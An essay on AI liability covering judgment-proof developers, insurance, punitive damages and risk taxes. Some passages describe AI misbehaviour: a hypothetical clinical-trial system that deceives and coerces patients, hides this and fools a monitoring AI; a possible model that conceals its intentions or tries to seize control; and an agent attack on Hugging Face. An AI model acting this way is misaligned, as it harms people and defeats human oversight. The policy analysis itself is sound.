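If a developer with $20 billion caused the $100 billion blackout, a court could order it to pay the full $100 billion, but the victims would collect at most $20 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The developer also has less reason to prevent the blackout, because it can lose at most $20 billion.

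### Why a poorer company takes less care

Shavell set out the economics in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Under strict liability, a company with assets A pays the full loss L if it can afford to. Otherwise it pays A and goes bankrupt. It therefore chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimize x + p(x) × min(L, A), where p(x) is the probability of an accident and min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A. The table applies this to the developer in the earlier example.

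| Precautions | Expected cost if it can pay in full | Expected cost with $70bn | Expected cost with $20bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0bn | $1.4bn | $0.4bn |
| Basic | $1.5bn | $1.2bn | $0.7bn |
| Thorough | $1.4bn | $1.28bn | $1.08bn |
| Extreme | $1.65bn | $1.55bn | $1.37bn |

A developer with $70 billion takes only basic precautions, and one with $20 billion takes none. Thorough precautions are still best for society, because the blackout does $100 billion of harm whoever bears it. The developer with $20 billion saves itself $680 million by skipping them and leaves society $600 million worse off.

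Negligence works somewhat better here. If courts treat thorough precautions as due care, a developer with $70 billion can spend $1 billion on them and owe nothing after an accident, which is less than the $1.2 billion it would expect to pay with basic precautions. Negligence therefore leads any developer with more than $50 billion to take thorough precautions, whereas strict liability does so only above about $83 billion. This counts against Weil's proposal, but only if courts can identify the right level of care.

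Limited assets can also encourage care, because a company that an accident could bankrupt spends money on precautions that it might otherwise lose to victims. The economist T. Randolph Beard made this point in a 1990 article, which Cristian Trout cites in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* But the effect is small when accidents are unlikely. If the developer with $20 billion spends $500 million on basic precautions, it has a 1% chance of losing that money to victims anyway, so the precautions effectively cost it only $5 million less.

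Trout reports that studies of environmental liability provide strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem. One of these studies, Judson Boomhower's 2019 paper on drilling companies, also found that compulsory insurance can help.

### Could the leading developers pay?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what an AI disaster would cost. At Weil's figure of $10 million a life, a disaster that killed 100 people would do $1 billion of harm. One that killed 10,000 would do $100 billion, and a pandemic that killed a million would do $10 trillion. Courts don't award a standard sum for each death, so the damages could be quite different from these figures.

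Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of any company that mainly sells AI, because it listed its shares in November 2026. It had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising another $79 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* also reports a private sale that raised $26 billion. The total is about $237 billion, before subtracting fees and anything the company has spent since September.

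Anthropic could therefore pay for the $100 billion blackout, and a developer that rich would choose thorough precautions in the example. But if the accident would cost $1 trillion, extreme precautions would be best for society, with a total cost of $4.8 billion against $5 billion for thorough ones. A developer that could lose only $237 billion would still choose thorough precautions.

Anthropic has also promised much of its money to others. It has signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, and $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year of September. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments outside that total. If a lawsuit took four years, the company could spend most of its current cash on computing before the victims won.

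If the company went bankrupt, the victims would probably have to share its assets with its suppliers. Suppose it had $200 billion left and owed $300 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers for broken contracts. If the two groups had equal priority, the victims would get $100 billion, a third of what they were owed. The suppliers might claim less than $300 billion if they could sell the computing capacity to somebody else.

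Anthropic's market value is far higher than its cash, and victims can't collect damages from market value. The company's value rose by roughly $600 billion to about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026). The company received none of that increase, which reflects a higher price for shares that other people already own.

Anthropic could sell more shares to pay damages, but it would have to do so just after a disaster. Buyers would know their money was going to victims, and they might expect customers to leave or the government to ban the model. Trout points out that an AI start-up's assets are mostly intangible ones, such as algorithms, reputation and the knowledge of its staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff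 could leave.

Google is in a stronger position to pay. At the end of June, it and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Google's advertising business would also probably keep earning money after an AI disaster. But a company's other businesses protect victims only if victims can collect damages from them. A parent company usually doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts, so a diversified company could limit its losses by putting its riskiest AI work in a subsidiary with little money.

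The other two leading American developers are harder to judge. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing and hasn't published comparable accounts.

Using financial figures from mid-2025, Trout found little evidence that the major developers were judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages. But he tested whether they could survive a $20 billion liability, which he chose because it was about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not because it was an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost. He thought Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, while smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. He wasn't sure about OpenAI, since its investors might either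 put in more money or rush to get out.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though he says it didn't fund this research. The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that companies are judgment-proof, so his finding about the largest developers doesn't obviously benefit his employer, although he recommends compulsory insurance for other reasons.

### What would the owners lose?

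A company's market value matters for deterrence even though victims can't collect it. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If an accident bankrupted Anthropic, its shareholders could lose about $2 trillion, far more than the $237 billion in cash. They would therefore want extreme precautions against a $1 trillion accident, just as society would.

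This is the best reason to doubt that rich developers are judgment-proof in practice. But it depends on the share price, and Anthropic's rose by more than 30% in a day. It also doesn't show that liability itself deters developers. If a disaster would destroy the company's business anyway, the owners already have a reason to prevent it, and the threat of a lawsuit adds little.

Evans and Gilpatric's model also shows that a company spends even less on safety than the basic judgment-proof model predicts if it fears bankruptcy from low earnings more than bankruptcy from an accident. Trout cites studies linking thin profit margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries. These findings fit the prediction, though tight budgets could also explain them.

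Anthropic has some reason to worry about its earnings. Its five largest computing deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That was more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Head Topics reports that revenue had grown to an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October. But the company still needs more growth to pay for what it has ordered, so delaying a model could be expensive.

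### Rivals, rescues and overconfidence

Competition can weaken liability's deterrent effect even on a company that can pay every claim. Suppose thorough precautions delay a model by a month, and a rival takes customers worth $200 million in profit. Thorough precautions now cost the developer $1.6 billion in total, while basic ones still cost $1.5 billion, so it chooses basic ones. Society hasn't lost the $200 million, because the rival gained it. In this example, losing more than $100 million in profit to rivals is enough to change the developer's choice.

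Trout thinks the race for market share also leads developers to invest too little in safety research compared with other research. Customers can correct some of this by avoiding models that might hurt them, but they have less reason to avoid a model that might black out a city they don't live in. Trout therefore expects competition to protect customers more than strangers.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it won't slow down alone. He also reports its claim that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, named commercial pressure as one reason that companies press on despite believing their technology could cause human extinction, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was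 speaking for himself. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would not bend to business pressure, as A News reports, but shareholders can't easily check whether he is keeping that promise.

Developers may also expect the government to rescue them. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. Bessent said the government would not shield the laboratories from liability, but a later administration might decide otherwise if hospitals and the armed forces depended on a bankrupt developer's models. In the example, a developer that could pay the full $100 billion would drop from thorough to basic precautions if it expected the government to cover just $20 billion.

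A rescue doesn't have to protect the owners. The government could keep the models running while wiping out the shareholders' stakes, or it could compensate victims and then sue the developer to recover the money. Either approach would preserve much of the deterrent if developers believed the government would follow through.

Overconfidence is harder to fix. Trout describes research showing that people sometimes treat very small probabilities as zero. He says companies in older industries, which have seen disasters happen, tend to handle such risks better. Mistakes about the risk also matter more when a company's assets are limited. A developer with $90 billion would choose thorough precautions if it judged the risk correctly, but basic ones if it underestimated the risk by a tenth.

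Managers have their own reasons to neglect rare disasters. Most hold a job for only a few years, and investors judge them on quarterly results. A manager who cuts safety spending can collect a bonus this year and will probably have left before anything goes wrong.

### Setting money aside in advance

A government could require every frontier developer to have at least $100 billion. In the example, this would restore the incentive to take thorough precautions, and the government wouldn't need to know what those precautions were.

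But the requirement could cost more than it saved. Suppose a developer releases one model a year and earns one percentage point less on the $100 billion than it would by investing the money in its business. The requirement then costs the developer $1 billion a year, while moving it from no precautions to thorough ones saves society only $600 million per model. The requirement would cost Anthropic less, because Anthropic already has the money, but would keep out nearly every new competitor.

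Trout also objects that if the law closes any company whose assets fall below a minimum, raising the minimum pushes more companies closer to closure. They might then cut safety spending to stay above it. He adds that a minimum would do nothing about the race for market share.

A minimum is also of little use if the company can spend the money before a court rules. A bond avoids this problem because the company deposits the money with a third party, or pays a guarantor to promise it, and victims can claim it even if the company goes bankrupt. A guarantor would want to know how risky the model was, so a bond with a guarantor works much like insurance.

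Somebody has to decide when the developer gets its deposit back. That is fairly easy for a mine, because an inspector can check whether the company has cleaned up the site. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded, so the government might have to hold the deposit for an open model indefinitely.

### Making shareholders, managers or rivals pay

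Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested, a rule called limited liability. An opinion article in Common Dreams calls this a privilege that the state grants on the assumption that companies insure against the harm they may cause or cover it some other way. A legislature could remove this protection for frontier AI. If Anthropic then left $500 billion of damages unpaid, a pension fund that owned 0.1% of the company would owe $500 million.

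Making shareholders liable for damages the company can't pay would give them a strong reason to ask about safety before investing. But ordinary savers could lose far more than they had put in, through funds they didn't choose. Rich investors would probably avoid the shares or hold them through shell companies with no other assets, which couldn't pay the damages either.

The same article proposes holding managers and directors personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they approve a model without due care or override safety findings. Neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf. Claimants could then reach personal wealth that limited liability would normally protect if the company failed. For Anthropic's seven founders, that could include the proceeds from the roughly $260 million of shares that each planned to sell when the company listed, according to Business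 Today.

Personal liability wouldn't compensate many victims. Each founder's remaining shares were worth more than $18 billion, but they could become worthless after a disaster. Personal liability would mainly affect managers who own little of the company and so lose little when it fails. The threat of prison could deter them even if they had no money. It might also drive cautious people out of these jobs, leaving the jobs to people who are sure nothing will go wrong. Because the proposal depends on due care, a court would again have to decide how much care was enough.

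Another option is to make the whole industry pay what one company can't. Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes the blackout, and four rivals must each pay $20 billion toward the rest. The victims get their full $100 billion, but the developer still loses only $20 billion, so it has no more reason to take precautions than if its rivals paid nothing.

The careless developer's rivals have a reason to make it more careful. If it moved from no precautions to thorough ones, each rival's expected bill would fall from $400 million to $80 million, saving them $1.28 billion in total. The developer would need only $680 million to make the change worthwhile, so the rivals could pay it to be careful and still save money. They could also offer it engineers or refuse to do business with it.

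However, each rival would prefer the others to pay, and all of them would need access to a competitor's laboratory. They might also need protection from antitrust law, like the waiver Amodei requested for safety discussions. If the disaster frightened investors and customers away from AI, all five companies could run short of money at once.

### Can compulsory insurance fill the gap?

Insurance could replace a distant threat of bankruptcy with a premium the developer pays now. If an insurer covered the full $100 billion and could see what precautions the developer took, it might charge $2 billion for a model with none and $400 million for one with thorough precautions, plus its own costs. Thorough precautions would then be the cheapest option even for a developer with only $20 billion. If the insurer couldn't see the precautions and charged everyone the same, the developer would save money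 by taking none.

The larger difficulty is that insurers may not be able to provide enough cover. Anthropic warns investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review. If Trout is right that commercial cover stops at about $20 billion, a developer with $20 billion of its own would have about $40 billion available for victims. That is twice what they could collect without insurance, but still less than the $50 billion at which even basic precautions become worthwhile to the developer.

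An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that didn't take thorough precautions. But those precautions would cost the developer $1 billion, and an insurer with only $20 billion at risk would save just $320 million in expected claims by insisting on them. A rival could cover the developer without the precautions for an extra $320 million, and the developer would be better off accepting.

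## What can liability do about harm that cannot be undone?

A developer with only $20 billion would at least lose that money if a court held it liable for the blackout. If its model killed everyone, it would pay nothing, because there would be no victims to sue, no court and no company. It would also pay nothing after a disaster that left people alive but destroyed the government. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a developer no extra reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Its owners and staff would want to avoid their own deaths, but those deaths are a tiny part of the loss.

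Liability can deter some harms that cannot be undone. The family of the man who died when his ventilator failed in the blackout can still sue, and the prospect of such a lawsuit can make a developer careful beforehand. That threat fails when the harm would make damages impossible to collect. In the AXRP interview, Weil applied the term "practically non-compensable" to extinction, to disasters that stop the courts from working, and to disasters such as a million deaths, which no company or insurer could pay for.

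In almost every American state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost by dying. Weil pointed out that if courts applied this rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. He doubted that a court would go that far, but he wanted legislatures to fix the rule because it also undervalues the harm from smaller disasters.

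### Making a developer pay for a near miss

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a developer caused a warning incident, meaning a smaller harm that it could pay for and that revealed a risk of a far larger one, the court would award the usual compensation. It would then add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk that the same conduct created.

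Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from the humans in charge and fools a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the patients ill, and they sue. Their injuries are not catastrophic, but the people who released the system could hardly have been confident that it would never do anything worse.

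Suppose 500 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $50 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. To make the developer bear that cost, its expected punitive damages must also be $1 billion. But it pays them only if a warning incident happens, so if the chance of one is 10%, the award must be $10 billion, or $20 million per patient.

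In general, the award must equal N/q, where N is the expected uninsurable loss and q is the chance of a warning incident that ends in a successful lawsuit. The table shows how quickly the award grows as warning incidents become less likely.

| Chance of a warning incident, q | Award needed | Could a developer with $20bn pay? | Could a developer with $237bn pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10bn | Yes | Yes |
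| 1% | $100bn | No | Yes |
| 0.1% | $1tn | No | No |

Weil doesn't always divide by q. In his version of the clinical trial, the system has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion, and the patients collect $2 billion in punitive damages. That covers the expected loss only if the warning incident was certain to happen. If the incident had a 10% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

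A formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can correct this. It multiplies N by the victims' injuries and divides by the total compensable harm that one would have expected from the developer's conduct. If that conduct carried a 10% chance of a $50 million injury, the expected harm is $5 million, and victims who suffer the injury collect ten times N, or $10 billion. But Weil also describes the total as the harm the system actually did. That reading would reduce the award to $1 billion, so a court would have to use the expected figure for the correction to work.

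Extinction itself is much harder for the scheme to cover. Weil's one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to an expected loss of $80 billion. If the chance of a warning incident was 10%, the award after one would have to be $800 billion to match that loss, more than three times the $237 billion that Anthropic had after its listing. Anthropic could pay the full award only if the model's chance of causing extinction was below about one in 3.4 million. Even if its shareholders also counted the possible loss of its $2 trillion market value, the scheme could fully account for the risk only up to a chance of about one in 400,000. Above that level the company's potential loss stops growing, so a model with a 1% chance of killing everyone would cost it no more in court than one with a one-in-400,000 chance.

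### Would a smaller disaster come first?

Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect warning incidents to be rare. He told AXRP that the scheme doesn't need many incidents, and in principle needs none, because a developer that thinks it has a 10% chance of facing a $10 billion award already has a reason to be careful. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, thought ten incidents would still be much better than one, because some victims don't sue and juries differ. Weil agreed, at the risk of sounding callous about the people hurt.

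Filan also worried that a system capable of causing a catastrophe might be able to hide its intentions until it was ready, which would make q smallest for the most dangerous models. Weil replied that a dangerous system might not bother to hide. The one in his example might care only about finishing the trial and not mind if people discovered the deception afterward. Another might try to seize control too early and fail, perhaps because it expected its developer to retrain it with different goals. He also thought that if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might. But he admitted that he didn't know how often this would happen, and that dangers with no near misses would need other policies.

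The attack on Hugging Face gives Weil's argument some support, because OpenAI's agents were capable of it long before anyone thought they could end civilization. The aftermath supports it less, because punitive damages require a successful lawsuit by a victim, and Hugging Face's chief executive had no plans to sue. If victims sued and won after only half of all warning incidents, courts would have to double the award to keep the same deterrent.

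Misuse may give even less warning. A terrorist who uses a model to design a contagious virus might fail several times without hurting anyone, and the first success could cause a pandemic. The failed attempts would leave no one with an injury to sue over, even if the police found out about them.

### Preventing the incident but keeping the danger

The scheme also assumes that preventing small incidents helps prevent the catastrophe. A developer could train its clinical system never to lie to patients without making it less likely to deceive anyone else. The lawsuits would stop, but the catastrophic risk would hardly change. Weil calls this a "Goodhart problem", after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it.

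He replies that awards should depend on how closely the two risks move together. Economists measure this with an elasticity. If precautions that halve the patients' expected injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

The full formula multiplies each victim's award by the ratio of the elasticity for that kind of injury to the average elasticity for all the injuries the system may cause. Suppose the system might deceive patients (elasticity 1) or overcharge them by mistake (elasticity 0.2), and the expected harm from each is the same. Of the $1 billion the developer should expect to pay, about $833 million would come from deception cases and $167 million from billing cases. The developer would then have much more reason to fix the deception than the billing errors.

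Dividing by q also makes it harder to profit from hiding the danger. If the developer halves the chance of a warning incident without reducing the catastrophic risk, the award doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, and the expected payment stays at $1 billion. But this works only while the developer can pay the full award. If the developer cuts the chance to 0.1%, the award should be $1 trillion. A developer with $237 billion would then expect to pay at most $237 million instead of $1 billion. If it eliminates warning incidents altogether, it pays no punitive damages.

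Developers would also want to settle quietly. The scheme would make that expensive if patients expected $20 million each. But Weil also discusses diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. If 90% went to the fund, the patients would get about $1.05 billion from a trial that cost the developer $10.05 billion. Both sides would then be better off settling for $2 billion. A legislature could prevent this by giving the fund a share of settlements too.

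### Could a jury estimate the risk?

Weil would ask a jury how risky a reasonable person with the developer's information would have thought the system was when the developer released it. The jury would not have to decide how likely AI in general is to cause extinction. Experts for each side would testify about possible routes to catastrophe and estimate, for each route, the chance that the system was capable of taking it and the chance that it would do so if it could. Adding up the routes would give a minimum for N, because the experts might have missed some.

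Suppose one expert considers a single route and estimates these chances at 2% and 0.5%. Their product is the 1 in 10,000 chance in the example, which gives a $10 billion award. The award falls to $100 million if the developer's expert thinks each chance is a tenth as large, and rises to $1 trillion if a more worried expert thinks each is ten times as large. Experts on AI disagree by at least this much.

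The incident complicates the estimate because it suggests that the system was more dangerous than people thought, but also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil wants the jury to estimate the risk as it stood at release. The incident can help experts decide which routes to catastrophe they should study, and it can show what the developer should have known, but the jury shouldn't assume the developer could have foreseen the failure in detail.

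He thinks juries can make large mistakes without ruining the scheme, provided they don't consistently award too much or too little. That is true only if developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries award $1 billion and half award $19 billion. The average award would be correct, but a developer with only $10 billion would pay $5.5 billion on average.

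Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. He also doubts that punitive damages would make clear to developers what to fix, and suspects that some would rather invest in good lawyers than in safety. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that would increase damages for each item an incident met on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil found the formula arbitrary, partly because a system can meet an item such as self-improvement to varying degrees. He would accept a statutory formula if someone found a good one whose inputs a jury could easily estimate.

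Weil's broader defense is that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of it. But some policies need a more precise estimate than others. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release only needs to know whether the risk is above an acceptable level, while a jury has to name a figure, and if it overestimates the risk tenfold, the award will be ten times too large.

### What if the developer doesn't believe in the risk?

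Weil acknowledged that liability alone would worry a company less if its leaders dismissed the danger. He gave the example of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who didn't really believe that AI could cause extinction.

A developer that thinks catastrophe is impossible might still respond to liability, because its costs depend on what a jury would believe. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the developer underestimates the chance of a warning incident. If the true chance is 10% but the developer thinks it is 0.1%, a $10 billion award adds only $10 million to the costs it expects, instead of $1 billion. Weil proposes requiring insurance, so that somebody more cautious also has to judge the risk.

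He doesn't claim to solve every case. If a system looked safe given everything anyone could have known and then killed everyone, he thinks no policy short of a ban on building such systems would have helped.

### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that was careless or even careful wouldn't have to pay them. State courts could drop this requirement, but Weil thinks they are unlikely to. He notes that Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky had argued long before that punitive damages should make up for harm that lawsuits don't cover, and that courts had not adopted their proposal.

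Even if state courts changed their minds, the US Constitution would limit the size of the awards. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver for $50,000 and assured him that his assets were safe. It then lost at trial and at first refused to pay the part of the judgment above his policy limit. The driver and his wife sued the insurer and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court found the punitive award unconstitutional, though Utah's highest court had defended it partly on the ground that the insurer's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Weil divides by q for much the same reason, to make up for the times a developer takes the risk and never pays.

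The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how the punitive award compared with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff and with civil penalties for similar conduct. It set no fixed ratio of punitive damages to compensation, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. If the compensation was already substantial, the limit might be lower. The Court thought a punitive award about equal to the $1 million in compensation would probably be right for the insurer.

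In the clinical trial, a $10 billion punitive award for a $50 million injury would be a ratio of 200 to 1. A 9 to 1 limit would cap the patients' punitive damages at $450 million. With a 10% chance of a warning incident, the developer would then expect to pay $45 million in punitive damages for a $1 billion risk. Under a 1 to 1 limit, it would expect to pay $5 million.

Courts have sometimes allowed higher ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. *Punishing Tobacco Industry Misconduct* describes an Oregon appeals court that allowed a ratio of almost 97 to 1 against the cigarette maker Philip Morris because it found fraud. The case for punishing a developer that took every known precaution would be much weaker. The Federalist Society recounts that Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented in the insurer's case because they thought the Constitution didn't limit the size of these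 awards. A future Court could adopt a different view from the majority's, but nobody could safely plan on it.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio. The Court held that a jury cannot punish a company for harming people who were not part of the lawsuit, according to Gibson Dunn (2007), a law firm that had filed a brief in the case. Troutman's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Punitive Damages Decision* explains that a jury may still consider harm to others as evidence that the conduct endangered the public and was especially reprehensible. But almost all of Weil's $10 billion is for danger to people other than the 500 patients. He could argue that the developer pays for creating a risk, not for injuring those people, but a court might see little difference.

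### Could a statute fix this?

A state legislature could abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil also thinks a statute might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice, since the Court wants people to know in advance what conduct the law will punish and how severely. A statute could also help when courts compare an award with civil penalties. In the insurer's case, the most relevant penalty was a $10,000 fine, which made the $145 million award look absurd. If a statute set a penalty of $10 billion for creating a $1 billion catastrophic risk, a matching award would look less arbitrary.

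But a statute can't overturn the Court's reading of the Constitution. Judges could still strike down a 200 to 1 award, or one that punished the developer for endangering strangers. A legislature might avoid the second problem by having the state collect the money as a civil penalty, since the state represents the strangers as well as the patients. The developer would then argue that the penalty was an excessive fine, which the Constitution also forbids.

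Politics is another obstacle. Weil told AXRP that American legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that tort reform nearly always means limiting liability. He hoped AI would be an exception, because making companies pay for risks is a milder step than banning large models. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School, he still presented punitive damages as part of his plan.

An American statute would also do little about a developer in China, although a catastrophe that began there could kill as many Americans. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but he concedes it may not be feasible. If a government took over its country's AI companies, it might not let people sue, and the threat of damages would probably affect it less than it would a private company.

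### Asking a judge to stop the developer

A court can issue an injunction, an order to stop, without waiting for a warning incident or putting a price on extinction. A company that couldn't pay damages can still obey an injunction. Judges usually grant one only when money couldn't repair the harm, and extinction easily meets that test.

A plaintiff who seeks a preliminary injunction to prevent irreparable harm can find it hard to show that the harm is likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the Navy's use of sonar near marine mammals, the Supreme Court said that a mere possibility of irreparable harm did not justify a preliminary injunction. A catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening is far from likely, even if its expected cost is $1 billion.

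In 2008, two men sued to stop American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create something that could destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle them to sue. The physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe, and nobody has equally good reasons to think future AI models will be. But someone suing to prevent harm from AI would still have to show a credible threat, and the developer would probably have the best evidence of it.

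An injunction is more realistic after a warning incident, because the plaintiff can point to an actual failure. California asked for one against OpenAI after such an incident. The order would still bind only the defendant, so a rival could continue with a similar model.

### Charging for the risk in advance

A government could instead tax the risk when a developer releases a system. In the clinical trial example, the tax would be $1 billion. The government wouldn't have to wait for a warning incident, estimate the chance of one, or charge ten times as much to make up for the times when none happened. For a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the tax would be $80 billion, which Anthropic could pay, unlike an $800 billion award.

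A tax due before release also bars a developer that can't pay it from legally releasing its model, so the public avoids the risk. Under liability alone, a developer that can't pay damages may release its model anyway and go bankrupt later.

Trout proposes something close to this. Developers would pay the government a fee, which he compares to a pollution tax, for every training run above a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they were in a regular survey. Each expert would also predict the other experts' answers, and the government would pay more for answers that were more common than predicted. In theory, experts then earn the most by answering honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to be honest too.

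Developers would want to understate the risk so that they pay lower fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee and making sure most of the experts are independent. He would use some of the money to supplement developers' contributions to shared safety research. He acknowledges that both the survey and funding methods need more testing.

Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, thinks a tax suits AI much less well than climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two models of the same size can pose very different risks. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. If the fee depended only on that, developers couldn't lower it by taking extra precautions. Weil would rather tax misalignment, a system's tendency to do things its makers didn't intend, but nobody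 can measure that reliably before a release. He adds that a government able to measure the risk that well could decide whether to allow the model instead of taxing it.

He expects liability to work better because a court sees how the system failed before it decides what the developer owes. For extinction, that advantage depends on getting a warning, while a tax based on a poor estimate would charge the developer something even without one. But Trout's experts would lose little if they all underestimated the risk in the same way. If anyone survived to file claims, an insurer that made the same mistake would have to pay them.

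## Can insurers set and enforce safety rules for AI?

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to examine a developer's precautions before selling a policy. Some scholars therefore want insurers to act as private safety regulators, an idea they call regulation by insurance.

### What an insurer can demand

Fire insurers once set and enforced safety rules for electricity. In 1894 they backed a laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, because they needed honest assessments of a new technology that could burn down the buildings they covered. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark now appears on billions of products. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the laboratory earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, who paid when its assessments were wrong.

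An insurer could treat a frontier developer in much the same way. It could charge less to cover a model with thorough precautions than one with basic precautions. It could make the developer pay the first $500 million of any claim, so that the developer still lost something from every accident. It could send engineers to inspect the environment where the developer tests its agents, and cover the tests only if the agents had no internet access. If the developer broke that condition, the insurer could refuse to pay. If the law also made cover compulsory, a developer that no insurer would accept would have to stop.

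Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars on safety, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that insurers developed crashworthiness tests long before the federal government did. They also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Insurers can profit by reducing the risk that makes people buy insurance. LawAI explains that lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract more customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it also keeps whatever it saves by preventing a claim.

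### When does insurance reduce harm?

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company whose insurer will cover a loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard.

Suppose a developer could pay for the whole $100 billion blackout in the earlier example. Without insurance, it chooses thorough precautions. If it buys $20 billion of cover at a price that doesn't depend on its precautions, it would have to pay only $80 billion of the damage itself. Excluding the premium, its total expected cost is then $1.32 billion with thorough precautions and $1.3 billion with basic ones, so it switches to basic ones and the risk of a blackout rises from 0.4% to 1%.

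An insurer that could see a developer's precautions would charge at least $80 million if they were thorough and $200 million if they were basic, to cover its expected claims. With those premiums included, the totals go back to $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion, and the developer chooses thorough precautions again. The premiums only restore the incentive that the insurer's own policy had removed.

In Trout's framework, insurance can reduce harm overall only if something was already making companies careless, such as limited assets, a race with rivals or overconfidence. How much of that carelessness insurance corrects depends on how well the insurer controls moral hazard.

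A developer that underestimates the risk by a fifth takes only basic precautions when it has no insurance. If an insurer judged the risk correctly and sold it $20 billion of cover at the right price, the developer would have just enough incentive to take thorough precautions. A developer that underestimated the risk by a quarter would need more than $33 billion of cover to have that incentive, which is more than Trout thinks commercial insurers will sell to one company.

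Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt strangers, because competition protects them less than it protects customers. Insurers also give large policies more attention, which people in the industry told him starts at around $100 million of cover. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent leaks sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, while cover for rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

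The type of insurer also matters. Most of the famous successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Those customers gain directly when the mutual prevents a loss, and they may know enough about one another's business to notice when one of them skimps on safety.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, are much less hopeful. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which Trout discusses at length, they argue that insurers often do little to reduce risk. One reason is competition. If an insurer spends $10 million teaching a developer to contain its agents, a rival that spent nothing can then offer the safer developer a lower premium. Insurers may also charge too little in order to win customers, or help a company appear careful without becoming safer.

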